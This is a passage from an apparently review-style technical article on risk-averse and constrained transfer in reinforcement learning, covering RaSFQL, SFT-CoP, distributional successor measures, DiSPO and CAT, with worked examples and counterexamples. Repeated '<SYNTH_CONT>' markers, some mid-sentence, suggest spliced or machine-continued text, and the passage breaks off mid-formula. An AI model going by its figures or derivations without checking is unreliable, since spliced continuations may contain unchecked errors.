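| Reacher, 2022 | 0.1 on every step | 4 training, 8 test | 100,000 | 10% | 10 |
| Safety Gym, 2022 | 1 on entry | 4 | 200,000 | 25% | 10 |

The 2022 rows describe the main comparison. Feng and colleagues set the fixed trap cost in Four-Room at 0.1 to match the expected penalty in the 2021 version, where traps carried a 5 per cent chance of a penalty of 2. The fixed cost removes the variance that RaSFQL is designed to avoid.

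Both papers present most of their returns and failure counts only as plots, with few exact figures in the text.

### RaSFQL gives up reward for fewer failures

In Four-Room, Gimelfarb and colleagues compared RaSFQL at β = −2 with SFQL, PRQL and RaPRQL. SFQL is the risk-neutral version of RaSFQL. PRQL (probabilistic policy reuse) sometimes follows an old policy while learning a new one, and prefers old policies that have recently earned high returns. RaPRQL adds to PRQL a penalty for actions whose outcomes the agent predicts poorly, with a weight ω that has the same role as β.

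RaSFQL generally collected less reward than SFQL, as expected of an agent that avoids the two dangerous rooms. RaSFQL's failures gradually declined over the 128 tasks, while SFQL's rose slightly. The agents took 12 per cent of their actions at random throughout, so a drop in exploration can't explain the decline. RaSFQL collected far more reward than PRQL and RaPRQL, and failed slightly less often than RaPRQL.

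A rough calculation shows why a risk-averse agent has little reason to collect the objects in the dangerous rooms. If the rest of the run is worth 2 to the agent, a failure reduces its return by 4 in total. One step in a trap then reduces the expected return by 0.2, so a risk-neutral agent should accept it for any object worth more than that. The step also adds a variance of 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.76. At β = −2, the mean-variance score subtracts all of this variance, so the object must be worth more than 0.96 to justify the step, and no object is worth more than 1.

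Gimelfarb and colleagues correctly say that the falling failure count is consistent with their Theorem 1, but it is weak support for the theorem. The theorem compares the utility of the combined policy with that of its source policies on one task, and does not cover failure counts over a sequence of tasks with different rewards. Ordinary learning about where the traps are could also produce the decline.

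The test of different β values is more informative. Gimelfarb and colleagues repeated the experiment at β = 0, −0.5, −1, −2 and −4:

| Change | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|
| RaSFQL, β from 0 to −4 | Falls by about 25% |
| RaPRQL, ω from 0 to −4 | Falls by about 75% |

The weights ω and β are not equivalent, because ω multiplies the size of prediction errors while β multiplies a variance, so an agent with ω = −4 might be more cautious than one with β = −4. Excess caution is not a good explanation for RaPRQL's lower reward, however, because RaPRQL generally also had more failures at each setting. Gimelfarb and colleagues tuned PRQL's two other settings for every ω, choosing the best of nine combinations by cumulative return. This should have favoured RaPRQL's reward, though perhaps at the expense of safety.

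At β = −1, −2 and −4, RaSFQL's cumulative failures kept growing, but more slowly as training went on. Only the plots indicate their scale. In Gimelfarb and colleagues' slides, the failure axis runs to 7,000, which would be about 55 per task.

They then froze the learned policies and tested them on 27 new tasks, one for every way of giving the three classes rewards of −1, 0 or 1, with 100 runs per task. Maps of the cells the agents visited show that RaSFQL almost always avoided the dangerous objects, while SFQL often went after them when the reward for them was positive. The agents had never trained on these reward combinations, so this is direct evidence that RaSFQL's caution transfers.

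### The arm that stops short of its target

In Reacher, the agent must choose between accuracy and safety. An arm that holds its tip exactly on a risky target receives an average reward of 1 − 0.035 × 3 = 0.895 per step. At the edge of the circle, 0.06 from the target, it receives 0.76 and never fails. Gimelfarb and colleagues chose these numbers so that a risk-neutral agent would enter the circle.

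Gimelfarb and colleagues don't calculate when a risk-averse agent should avoid the centre, but the threshold can be worked out from their settings. With γ = 0.9, the discounted mean returns are 8.95 at the centre and 7.6 at the edge. Failures give the return at the centre a variance of about 1.6, so the mean-variance score is higher at the edge once β is below about −1.7. The threshold is about −0.84 if the code omitted the factor of ½, as the printed rule for these tests does. Both values are within the range they tested, which went down to −4.

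At β = −3, the risk-averse arm usually hovered as close to the target as it could while staying outside the circle. The number of failures fell sharply as β became more negative and levelled off at around β = −4.

RaSFC51, the version that learns histograms, had considerably fewer test failures than SFC51, its risk-neutral counterpart. This is the most controlled comparison in the 2021 paper, because both agents use the same kind of network and training and differ only in β. A separate comparison, without risk aversion, tested the histograms against an older successor-feature network that learns only means. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that learning a distribution makes training more stable, which would benefit both SFC51 and RaSFC51.

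The remaining baselines, C51 and RaC51, do not use successor features. Each uses one network that takes the target's position as an input. Gimelfarb and colleagues scaled returns so that an untrained C51 agent scores 0 and a C51 agent fully trained on that target scores 1. All four of RaSFC51's training policies passed 0.75 almost immediately. RaC51 never performed satisfactorily on two of the four training targets, and both baselines did much worse than RaSFC51 on the test targets.

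But C51 and RaC51 generally had fewer failures than the agents with successor features. Gimelfarb and colleagues attribute this to C51 and RaC51 not reaching some of the targets, which is plausible, since an arm that never gets to a risky circle can't fail there. A failure count alone is therefore a poor measure of safe behaviour, so they divided normalised return by the number of failures. On this measure, RaSFC51 had a clear advantage over RaC51 at β = −3 and −4. At −4 the two had about the same number of failures, so the advantage came from RaSFC51's higher return.

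Gimelfarb and colleagues also divided the mean of the whole return by its standard deviation for each task. RaSFC51 generally had the highest ratios at β between −3 and −1, but it did not consistently beat SFC51, even though it avoided the risky circles.

Its worst runs suggest that errors in the learned policy added some variance, even though avoiding the circles removed the variance that the designers had put into the environment. In some of these runs, the agent settled on a poor policy or the arm became unstable. In others, the agent misjudged the utility of states on an unfamiliar task. In the most extreme cases, numerical errors accumulated until the agent lost control of the arm.

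One trial of RaSFC51 took 28 to 36 hours on a workstation, compared with 6 to 8 for RaC51, because RaSFC51 had to train four networks instead of one.

### SFT-CoP when every trap step costs something

Feng and colleagues compared SFT-CoP with two agents that transfer policies and two that don't. The transfer agents were SFQL, which received the cost as part of its reward, and RaSFQL with β = −2 (which they write as 2). The non-transfer agents were constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard safe-learning algorithm, and primal-dual Q-learning (PDQL), which learns a policy and a Lagrange multiplier together.

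SFT-CoP earned more reward and had fewer failures than CPO and PDQL, especially on later tasks. This is good evidence that transfer saves training time, but not that SFT-CoP is safer than a fully trained constrained agent, because CPO and PDQL did not converge within the steps allowed. In Reacher, for instance, CPO needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy, but each task lasted only 100,000.

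SFT-CoP also generally had the fewest failures of the three transfer methods. SFQL and RaSFQL kept collecting dangerous objects in Four-Room and entering the unsafe regions in the other two domains.

This behaviour is largely predictable from their objectives. In Safety Gym, the risky button is still worth 3, 0, 4 and 2 across the four tasks after the cost is added to the reward, so SFQL has an incentive to enter the trap in three of them. In Reacher, the centre of a circle carries a cost of 0.1 per step, while staying at the edge loses 0.24 through lower accuracy. The trap cost is also fixed, so it adds no variance for RaSFQL to avoid. The comparison confirms that a variance penalty can miss a predictable harm. However, an engineer who cared about the traps would have raised their cost, and Feng and colleagues did not test SFQL or RaSFQL with a higher cost.

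The limits given to SFT-CoP were far stricter. In Four-Room, with γ = 0.95, a single trap step breaks the limit of 0.000005 unless it happens after about step 193 of a 200-step episode. In Safety Gym, any entry into a trap during the 500 steps breaks the limit. SFT-CoP was therefore under a near-ban on entering traps, while the other two agents could enter them and incur a penalty.

Discounting made the cost limit in Reacher loose. The limit was 0.1, the undiscounted cost of one unsafe step. With γ = 0.9, an arm that enters a risky circle after 22 steps and stays for the remaining 478 has a discounted cost of about 0.098, measured from the start, so it complies. SFT-CoP avoids this behaviour only because it re-estimates λ from the arm's current state during the run. Measured from inside the circle, staying there has a discounted cost close to 1, ten times the limit.

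Random exploration caused many of the remaining failures. When Feng and colleagues turned it off after task 64 in Four-Room, SFT-CoP's cumulative failures almost stopped increasing for the rest of the sequence. This is the strongest safety evidence in the paper because it separates the learned policy from the random actions. It also means that the failures came mostly from learning, which would matter for a robot that has to learn outside a simulator.

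They also varied the threshold τ in Four-Room. Tighter thresholds led to fewer failures, and the estimated safety values moved in line with the thresholds.

### Random rewards and random failures

In a variant of Four-Room, Feng and colleagues added objects that gave a positive reward only 5 per cent of the time. RaSFQL avoided these objects. SFT-CoP did not have this problem, because its objective does not penalise variance.

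The same flaw made the mean-variance formula reject objects that could only add reward. If an object gives a reward of 2 with probability 5 per cent and nothing otherwise, its mean-variance score at β = −2 is −0.09, which is worse than getting nothing. Its exact entropic utility is about +0.025, although a value this small may not justify a detour. The experiment's results therefore reflect the approximation more than the utility that Theorem 1 covers.

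Feng and colleagues then reintroduced the random failures from the 2021 experiments, with a probability of 5 per cent per step in Four-Room and 3.5 per cent in Reacher. They report that SFT-CoP and RaSFQL were about equally safe, but they give the results only as plots and used a single level of risk aversion. Since failures in the 2021 arm experiments kept falling until β reached about −4, RaSFQL might have failed less often with stronger risk aversion, though presumably it would also have earned less reward.

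A constraint on expected cost could not distinguish the steady warehouse robot from the erratic one, but the same kind of constraint handled random failures here because its limit was near zero. An expected cost of zero is possible only if no run has any cost, so a policy that meets such a limit has no tail of high-cost runs. These experiments don't test a looser limit.

Failures were also frequent enough for the agents to learn from. An agent that spends 20 steps in a Four-Room trap has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least once, and the agents trained for 2.56 million steps in total. Neither paper tests failures as rare as one in a thousand runs.

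### Does the estimated λ matter?

Feng and colleagues also tested how much SFT-CoP depends on its estimate of λ. In Four-Room, they compared fixed values of 0 and 1 with λ estimated by Algorithm 1 at three frequencies. On average, all three estimates led to fewer failures than either fixed value.

They interpret this as support for their theory, in which an accurate λ is important, but the published settings suggest a simpler explanation. In this domain the algorithm's step size at iteration t is 1,000/t. If the stored policy with the highest reward enters a trap once, 20 steps ahead, its discounted cost is 0.1 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.036, so the first update raises λ from 0 to about 36. Each trap step then carries a penalty of 3.6 units of reward, more than any single object is worth.

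If the algorithm then switches to a stored policy that never enters a trap, λ should start to fall, but only by 0.005/t at iteration t, because that policy exceeds the threshold by only 0.000005. A billion iterations would lower λ by only about 0.1 in total. If the code used these settings, the first few large steps mostly determined λ, which barely changed afterwards. Proposition 2 still applies because it guarantees only eventual convergence.

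The experiment therefore compares two low values of λ with an estimated value that was probably very high. It shows that λ = 1 is too low to enforce a near-ban on traps, because a trap step then carries a penalty of only 0.1, while an object can give a reward ten times as large. It doesn't show that the estimate was accurate or that λ needed to be estimated at all. A fixed λ of 50 would have been a useful comparison, and it might have done just as well given exact values and a safe stored policy. Estimating λ should matter more under a moderate limit.

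### New goals among the same hazards

The hazards in these domains stay in place while the rewards change. The traps in Four-Room are in the same cells for all 128 tasks, and the circles in Reacher are already present when the arm trains on its four targets. In Safety Gym, only the rewards for the buttons change. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can pursue new goals among familiar hazards. For example, Feng and colleagues' agent had spent 1.28 million steps in the same grid by the time they turned off exploration.

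SFT-CoP was also designed to handle changes in the safety rule, but none of the three domains includes such changes. A version of Four-Room with two types of trap, only one of them dangerous in each task, would test this without a new simulator. The five-by-five trap grid of 2021 already worked this way, but only as an illustration with one target task.

In the 2021 experiments, Gimelfarb and colleagues also gave the agents exact features, including one that indicates failure, and in Reacher they supplied the weights of each new task. In Safety Gym, the state includes an indicator for being inside a trap. An agent that had to learn its features from camera images could fail to learn one that represents a hazard, and no value of β or λ would correct that.

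More runs on the same map would not settle these questions. The thirty runs in Four-Room give a good estimate of how much randomness in training affects the result, but their error bars don't cover other arrangements of traps, which could change the balance between reward and danger.

Each paper also evaluates its own method, and small choices such as β = −2 or a trap cost of 0.1 can decide which method does better. The 2022 experiments are partly an independent check on the earlier ones, since Feng and colleagues worked in a different research group and ran RaSFQL under the 2021 failure probabilities. They found RaSFQL about as safe as their own method under those conditions, which is fairly credible support for it because they had no obvious reason to favor a competing method.

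## 2024 onward: learning whole return distributions and controlling the worst outcomes

In 2021, Gimelfarb and colleagues kept only the means and covariances of the feature totals, because a table of their joint distribution would have been too big to store. A list of sampled totals is far smaller, since 51 samples of 13 features take up only 663 numbers. By 2024, researchers were training networks to produce such samples, from which an agent can calculate a stored policy's whole return distribution on a new task, and its CVaR. But even if the CVaR is accurate, using GPI to choose the action with the best CVaR in each state can produce a policy worse than one of those it combines.

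### A separate record for every run

The occupancy measure averages a policy's visits over many runs. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, keep the runs separate. If a run passes through the states X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, its visit record is

M = (1−γ) × (δ(X₀) + γδ(X₁) + γ²δ(X₂) + …),

where δ(x) is a weight of 1 on state x. The weights add up to one, so M gives the share of discounted time that this run spends in each state. It varies from run to run. The distributional successor measure is the probability distribution of M for each starting state, which makes it a distribution over distributions.

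Their example is a T-shaped maze in which the policy takes the agent to the fork and then turns it back, right or left with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Each run produces one of three records, with these probabilities. The occupancy measure averages them into a single record that no run produces.

For any reward r that depends only on the state, the return of each individual run is the average of r under that run's record, divided by 1−γ. The agent can therefore use a stored policy's records to calculate the return of each run under a new reward, which gives the policy's return distribution without further training.

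This removes both approximations that RaSFC51 needed. The agent can apply the exact formula for entropic utility to the list of returns instead of truncating an expansion. For the policy that loses 20 once in a hundred runs, exact records give the correct utility of −10.8 at β = −0.5. The agent also doesn't need to treat features as independent, because all the feature totals of a run come from the same record. For the factory that sells one product and pays to store the other, the estimated variance is correctly zero.

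The restriction to rewards that are a fixed function of the state matters because, when rewards are random, two runs with the same record can have returns with different variances. Wiltzer and colleagues give an example with γ ≈ 0.618. After the same first state, one run visits state A and then spends two steps in B, while another visits B and then spends two steps in A. Both have the same record because γ = γ² + γ³. If the reward in A is random noise with a variance of 1, the return has a variance of 0.38 on the first route and 0.20 on the second. The traps in the 2021 experiments caused failures at random, so a designer would have to make "failed" a separate state before using this method there.

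In principle, the averages contain the missing information. The same paper proves that the occupancy measures from all starting states determine the policy's transition probabilities, which determine the distribution of records. But to recover that distribution, an agent would have to invert a matrix with one row per state and then reconstruct whole runs from the result, which is impractical in a large environment. An agent that stores only a few features, such as the number of steps spent in the hazard, can't do this.

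### Learning the records

Visit records obey a Bellman equation of their own. If X′ is the random next state, then

M(x) has the same distribution as (1−γ)δ(x) + γM(X′).

The equation doesn't include the reward. Each application of it brings any two candidate solutions closer by a factor of γ, so applying it repeatedly converges to the correct solution when the state space is compact (roughly, closed and bounded).

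Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the solution with m generative networks, which they call a δ-model. Given a starting state, each network generates random states, and the distribution of those states is one visit record. The m records have equal weight. After a transition from x to x′, the algorithm builds m target records for x. A sample from each target is x with probability 1−γ and otherwise a state generated by one of the networks starting from x′.

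Training then needs a distance between two sets of records, and the loss builds it in two levels:

1. It compares two records by drawing states X and X* from one, and Y and Y* from the other. If κ measures how similar two states are, the squared distance is D² = E[κ(X, X*) + κ(Y, Y*) − 2κ(X, Y)]. This is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is zero when the records are the same.
2. It turns this distance into a similarity between records, k = 1/√(1 + D²/σ²), where σ sets the scale. It then calculates the MMD again, this time treating whole records as the points and k as their similarity.

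Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the predictions, the loss is the average of k(θ_i, θ_j) − 2k(θ_i, target_j) over all pairs, where θ_i is the i-th predicted record. The negative term pulls the predictions towards the targets. The positive term penalises predictions for resembling each other, and without it they could all converge to the same typical record.

Two additions improved training. The targets use five observed steps before relying on the networks' own predictions, which lowers the weight on those predictions from 95 to 77 per cent at γ = 0.95. The algorithm also learns the similarity κ during training, which nearly halved the error of the predicted returns.

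### Ranking policies under rewards the agent never trained on

Wiltzer and colleagues tested return predictions on a pendulum, with 51 records and 3 million training steps. They used four rewards that were not used in training, three of them designed to imitate new constraints, such as an obstacle below the horizon. Their method predicted distributions closer to those of real runs than three alternatives did. One alternative simulated runs with a learned one-step model, whose errors accumulated over each run. Another was an ensemble of networks, each trained separately on the average occupancy. The ensemble did about as well as a forecaster who knew the true mean return and ignored all variation. This makes sense because disagreement among separately trained networks reflects epistemic uncertainty, not aleatoric uncertainty.

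The test most relevant to risk used a windy grid, where gusts push the agent into the corners. The researchers trained δ-models for two policies and used them to rank the policies under two new rewards, by mean return and by CVaR at α = 0.4. All four rankings were correct. Under one of the rewards, the rankings by mean and by CVaR differed, so a method that predicts only means must get one of them wrong.

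Wiltzer and colleagues write that no other method could do this. They may well be right about full return distributions, but RaSFQL could already rank stored policies on a new task by a mean-variance score. They also say the 2021 work ignores the joint distribution of the features. That is fair to RaSFC51 but not to RaSFQL, which learns a full covariance matrix.

Four comparisons at α = 0.4 provide little evidence about rare disasters. The model for the windy grid had only four records, so its CVaR at that level is 0.625 times the worst return plus 0.375 times the second worst. Four records may be right for a grid with four corners, but a designer won't usually know how many kinds of run to expect. Even 51 equally weighted records can't represent an event with a probability of 1 per cent, because each has a weight of 1/51. The entropic utility at β = −0.5 is −12.1 if one record shows the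 loss of 20, and 0 if none does. The true value is −10.8, so missing the loss altogether produces a much larger error.

### How the error grows with the number of features

If the designer has already chosen the features φ, the agent only needs to learn the joint distribution of their totals, rather than record every state. In *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) gave a practical algorithm for learning this distribution, with a convergence guarantee. For each state, the algorithm draws m next states, picks one stored total at random from each, multiplies it by γ and adds the current features. The m results become the state's new stored totals.

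The error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, m. For one common choice of distance, it grows with the square root of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from one feature to 13 therefore takes about 13 times as many samples for the same bound. This is much slower growth than that of a table, whose size increases exponentially with the number of features.

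But the distance in the theorem, an MMD, is a poor guide to safety because it gives little weight to rare events. Suppose the only feature is the loss itself, and the agent predicts a certain return of 0 when there is a 1 per cent chance of losing 20. The MMD for this error is the same as for predicting −0.002 when the return is certain to be 0. An agent could therefore meet a strict accuracy target and still miss the possible loss of 20 entirely.

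### Choosing the best outcome in the data

The work above evaluates policies the agent already has. In *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) aimed to find a good policy for a new reward without any stored policies. Their method, DiSPO, learns from a fixed dataset of transitions without rewards. They use "successor feature" to mean the discounted feature total of one run, not its expectation. "Outcome" is a clearer word for this total.

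DiSPO trains two diffusion models, networks that generate samples by gradually removing noise. One learns which outcomes follow each state in the data, and the other learns which action leads towards a given outcome. For a new task, the agent estimates w by regression and searches for the outcome with the highest w·ψ among those whose estimated probability is at least a set minimum. It then takes an action that leads towards that outcome and repeats the search in the next state.

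The theory assumes that the environment is deterministic, so an agent can reproduce any outcome in the data by repeating the actions that led to it. If the environment is also finite and the data contain every possible transition, DiSPO finds an optimal policy.

When transitions are random, DiSPO can treat a lucky outcome as one the agent can reliably produce. Suppose, in two invented environments, that half the runs in the data take a safe action that always earns 5. In the first environment, the other half take a gamble that earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. In the second, 5 per cent of runs take an action that always earns 10, and 45 per cent take one that always earns nothing. Both datasets therefore contain returns of 5 in half the runs, 10 in 5 per cent and 0 in 45 per cent. DiSPO selects 10 as its target in both environments. It earns 10 every time in the second, but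 averages 1 in the first, where the safe action would have guaranteed 5.

Raising the minimum probability doesn't help, because an outcome may be rare for either reason. Telling the two cases apart requires the distribution of outcomes after each action, which DiSPO doesn't use when it picks its target. Its rule ranks a gamble by its best result, whereas a cautious designer would want to rank it by its worst results, as CVaR does.

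On each of 12 simulated robot tasks, DiSPO scored higher than all three methods based on successor features. In a medium-sized maze it scored 631, against 418 for the best alternative. One model-based method was far better at making a one-legged robot hop forward, scoring 982 against DiSPO's 566. Zhu and colleagues note that the maze data were collected with noise in the actions, and take the results as a sign that DiSPO tolerates some randomness. This is weak evidence, because small disturbances to a robot's legs largely average out over a run, unlike a single chance event that decides the whole result.

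### An accurate CVaR can still mislead GPI

Suppose instead that the agent knows the exact return distribution of each of several stored policies. It could then run GPI with CVaR in place of expected return. The following counterexample is not from any of the papers discussed here, and it involves no estimation error.

Half of all runs from the start state earn 100 whatever the agent does. The other half reach a state D, where policy 1 earns 4 and policy 2 earns 0 or 10 with equal chance. The agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.5, which is the mean return of the worst half of runs.

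| | CVaR from the start | CVaR from D |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |
| GPI, choosing by CVaR in each state | 4 | 4 |

Policy 2 is better from the start, because its worst half of runs, those that reach D, earn 5 on average. But at D, GPI compares 4 with 0, the worst half of a coin toss, and takes policy 1's action. The combined policy therefore scores 4, less than policy 2. If the coin toss paid 90 instead of 10, policy 2 would score 45 from the start and GPI would still score 4.

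The mistake is to apply α = 0.5 again at D. Every run that reaches D is already in the worst half of all runs from the start, so the right criterion there is the plain mean. The right level of caution at a state depends on how the other runs turned out, which the state doesn't include.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, identified the general condition that CVaR violates, which they call indifference to mixtures. It requires that if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every state, it remains at least as good when the state is random. In the example, policy 1 is better at D and equal elsewhere, but it becomes worse when reaching D is random. They prove that for any objective without this property, there is an environment in which an agent can have the best achievable return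 distributions, act greedily on them, and still fall short of the optimum.

The entropic utility passes this test, so GPI works with it. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a result by Marthe and colleagues that, in undiscounted tasks of limited length and without extra information in the state, planning of this kind can optimise only the mean return and exponential utilities.

### Choosing one policy, or applying CVaR at every step

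The simplest fix is to calculate the CVaR of every stored policy from the start state, choose the best policy and follow it to the end. In the example, the agent chooses policy 2, which has a CVaR of 5. As when the agent picks a single policy under a safety constraint, estimation errors lower the result by at most 2ε. The distributional successor measure provides the return distributions needed to calculate each CVaR. But the agent can't combine policies within a run, and it must keep following policy 2 at D, even though that policy looks worse there.

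Another repair is to change the objective. Nested CVaR, which some papers call iterated CVaR, applies the risk measure at every step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ CVaR_α[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the nested value of continuing from the next state. Because it has a Bellman equation, some policy that depends only on the state is optimal. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied how much data an agent needs to find it. They don't discuss GPI, but CVaR has monotonicity and cash invariance, the two properties that carried the entropic proof. The same steps show that GPI with nested values is at least as good as every stored policy, up to 2ε/(1−γ).

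This guarantee, though, applies to nested CVaR, which is a different quantity from ordinary CVaR. In the example, nested CVaR at α = 0.5 gives policy 2 a value of 0 from the start, because it takes the worst half of the runs and then the worst half of those, which amounts to averaging the worst quarter. With α = 0.1 and five random steps in a row, the value can depend on the worst 0.001 per cent of runs. Deng and colleagues describe the nested version as more cautious because it keeps the agent out of catastrophic states at every point, whereas ordinary CVaR can allow visits to them if the total return remains acceptable. A designer may prefer the nested version for that protection, but α no longer has a simple meaning for the run as a whole.

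Nested CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary that can, at each step, multiply the probability of any next state by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. At γ = 0.9, the bounds of Deng and colleagues imply that learning with α = 0.1 requires between about 90 and 1,000 times as many samples as learning with the ordinary mean in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bounds assume a simulator that can start from any state and action.

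The nested risk measure also makes transfer harder. The task weights w sit inside the risk measure at every step, so the agent can't compute a policy's nested value on a new task from a list of whole-run totals. It has to solve the Bellman equation again for each w.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

The remaining repair keeps CVaR of the whole return and gives the agent the information that D lacks. It rests on another formula for CVaR:

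CVaR_α[G] = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] }.

Here b is a target for the return, and the expectation is the average amount by which runs fall short of it. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise this average shortfall, which has a Bellman equation if the agent tracks how much of the target remains. After a reward r, the remaining target is (b − r)/γ. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this idea for CVaR in 2011. Ávila Pires and colleagues generalised it to other objectives and to vectors of rewards. They call the negative of the remaining target the "stock".

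They also show that GPI works again if the agent compares stored policies by state and stock together. The counterexample, with no discounting and no reward before D, shows how:

| Target b | Average shortfall at D, policy 1 | Average shortfall at D, policy 2 | GPI follows | Value of the formula from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | Policy 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Either | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | Policy 2 | 5 |

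The highest value is 5, at a target of 10, and with that target GPI chooses correctly at D. The agent has to search for the target before the run. Ávila Pires and colleagues propose a grid search and note that the grid's range has to be worked out case by case.

The same update, (b − r)/γ, would have stopped the delivery robot from using its hazard budget twice, but SFT-CoP leaves it out. The update also allows a stricter constraint, in which the agent minimises the average amount by which individual runs exceed the limit instead of limiting the expected cost. With a limit of one hazard step, the steady warehouse robot has an average excess of 0 and the erratic one 0.9, although their expected costs are equal. An average excess of zero means that a run stays within the limit with probability 1.

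The method can fail in tasks without a time limit if the designer instead maximises the probability of reaching the target. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example in which the agent can collect a reward of 1 now or wait. Discounting shrinks the reward but never to zero, so waiting one more step doesn't lower the probability of a positive return. An agent that checks only one step ahead can therefore wait forever. Average shortfall avoids this problem because it changes smoothly with the return.

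Errors also have a larger effect on CVaR. Minimising the shortfall is an ordinary expected-return problem on the enlarged state, so the first GPI theorem applies and bounds the loss by 2ε/(1−γ). The CVaR formula then divides this loss by α. At γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, an error of ε in the shortfalls can therefore lower CVaR by up to 400ε, even if the run starts with the right target.

The main drawback for transfer is that average shortfall isn't linear in w, so the agent can't calculate it from the stored means ψ. It can use sampled feature totals instead. For each sample, it calculates the return under the new w and compares it with the remaining target, then averages the shortfalls. This takes one pass over the samples instead of one dot product, but needs no training on the new task. Neither Ávila Pires and colleagues nor the two papers on learned distributions describe this combination,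 but it follows from their results for stored policies that ignore the reward so far.

Policies trained to maximise CVaR act differently when the reward they have collected, measured by their own old task, is behind target. To predict what such a policy will do on a new task, the agent must know the discounted total of each feature collected so far and store a separate distribution of future totals for each combination of those totals. With 13 features, this requires the kind of table that sampling had made unnecessary.

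## 2024–2026: risk defined by the states and actions a policy visits

Return distributions describe how badly a run can turn out, but a designer often knows something simpler, such as which part of the floor is dangerous, and wants the agent to spend little time there. The designer can express this as a penalty on the policy's occupancy measure, which describes how the policy divides its time among states and actions. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues combined such penalties with GPI in 2024. However, most of these penalties can't be written as a sum over time steps, which GPI requires of its objective.

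### Caution as a penalty on occupancy

A linear program can solve a small MDP by choosing the entries of the occupancy measure d directly, subject to constraints which ensure that some policy could produce them. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, subtracted a penalty from its objective:

maximise (expected return of d) − cρ(d).

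The function ρ is called a caution function, and c sets its weight. The entries of d are scaled to sum to one. If ρ is convex, the penalised problem remains easy to solve. The number of samples the paper's algorithm needs grows almost in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, as it would without a penalty.

One of their examples is a barrier. If x is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in a danger zone and δ is the limit on that share, then

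ρ(d) = −log(δ − x).

For δ = 0.5, the penalty and its slope are:

| Share of time in danger, x | Penalty ρ | Slope, 1/(δ − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 0.5 or more | Infinite | – |

Multiplied by c, the slope acts like a Lagrange multiplier that rises as the policy approaches its limit.

Another example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an expert's occupancy measure, which is zero if the policy divides its time exactly as the expert does. If the expert spends 90 per cent of the time on the road and 10 per cent on the verge, a policy that splits its time equally between them has a penalty of 0.51. The penalty is infinite if the policy goes anywhere the expert never went.

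Zhang and colleagues tested this penalty on a 10-by-10 grid. The expert was an old policy from a task in which one area carried a reward of −5. In the new task that reward was 0 and the dynamics had also changed, but the penalised agent still avoided the area. They compare this to a mouse that refuses food after someone has switched off the current that used to electrify it. The old policy sped up learning, but a penalty of this kind also preserves the expert's avoidance when there is no longer a reason for it.

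A third penalty, the variance of the reward per step, is easy to confuse with the variance of the return. Suppose a policy earns nothing for nine steps and 10 on the tenth, in every run. Its return has zero variance, but its per-step variance is 9, ignoring discounting. At any c above 10/9, a policy that earns nothing would score higher.

The method has to solve the problem again for every new reward. Zhang and colleagues also left deriving Bellman equations for the method to future work, and GPI depends on such an equation.

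### Why the second shortcut costs more

Suppose a robot's runs last ten steps, with no discounting. Each run passes two junctions, and at each the robot can take a shortcut that earns 3 extra reward but puts it in the danger zone for three steps. With δ = 0.5, the first shortcut raises x from 0 to 0.3 and adds 0.92 to the penalty. The second raises x to 0.6, which exceeds the limit and makes the penalty infinite.

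A linear penalty would be the same for both shortcuts, and the designer could subtract it from the reward. With the barrier, the penalty for the second shortcut depends on whether the robot took the first. It can also depend on what happens in other runs. Since d averages over all runs, time the policy spends in danger in one run raises the penalty for danger in another.

A non-linear penalty therefore prevents the split into immediate reward and future value that the GPI proof relies on. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that standard dynamic programming and actor-critic learning methods can't directly solve such problems.

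### One penalty for each stored policy

El Hajj Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *CAT*, short for Caution-Aware Transfer, train the source policies without any risk term and introduce caution only on the target task. Their reason is that a designer may not know the target's dangers in advance, and that policies trained for return alone may be more varied. CAT gives each action under each stored policy the score

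W_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − cρ(d_i),

where d_i is the occupancy measure of source policy i. The agent takes the action with the highest score under any stored policy. At c = 0, this is the GPI rule of Barreto and colleagues. As in their method, successor features supply Q_i.

The penalty in this formula belongs to the policy as a whole and is the same for every action. Suppose the robot at the two junctions has stored one policy, which always avoids the danger zone:

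| First move, then stored policy | Extra reward | CAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 3 | 3 − 0.69c |
| Detour | 0 | −0.69c |

The robot chooses the shortcut at any value of c, and then chooses the second shortcut too. It spends six of its ten steps in the danger zone and breaks the limit, although its only stored policy never enters the zone. The value of c affects which stored policy's values the agent uses, but not how it ranks the actions under that policy, so c has no effect on behaviour when only one policy is stored.

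A better score would use the occupancy measure that follows each action. This would be easy in the grid tests of El Hajj Chehade and colleagues, where every state has its own feature, so ψ(s, a) already gives that measure up to scale. The shortcut's penalty would then be 1.61 instead of 0.69, and the robot would take the detour once c exceeded about 3.3. But at c = 2 it would take the first shortcut. If its score for the second shortcut then left out the three steps from the first, it would take that one too and break the limit.

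### A bound that plain GPI beats

The paper's Theorem 1 compares CAT with the best cautious policy for the target. Write Q̃ for expected return minus c times the policy's penalty. Then

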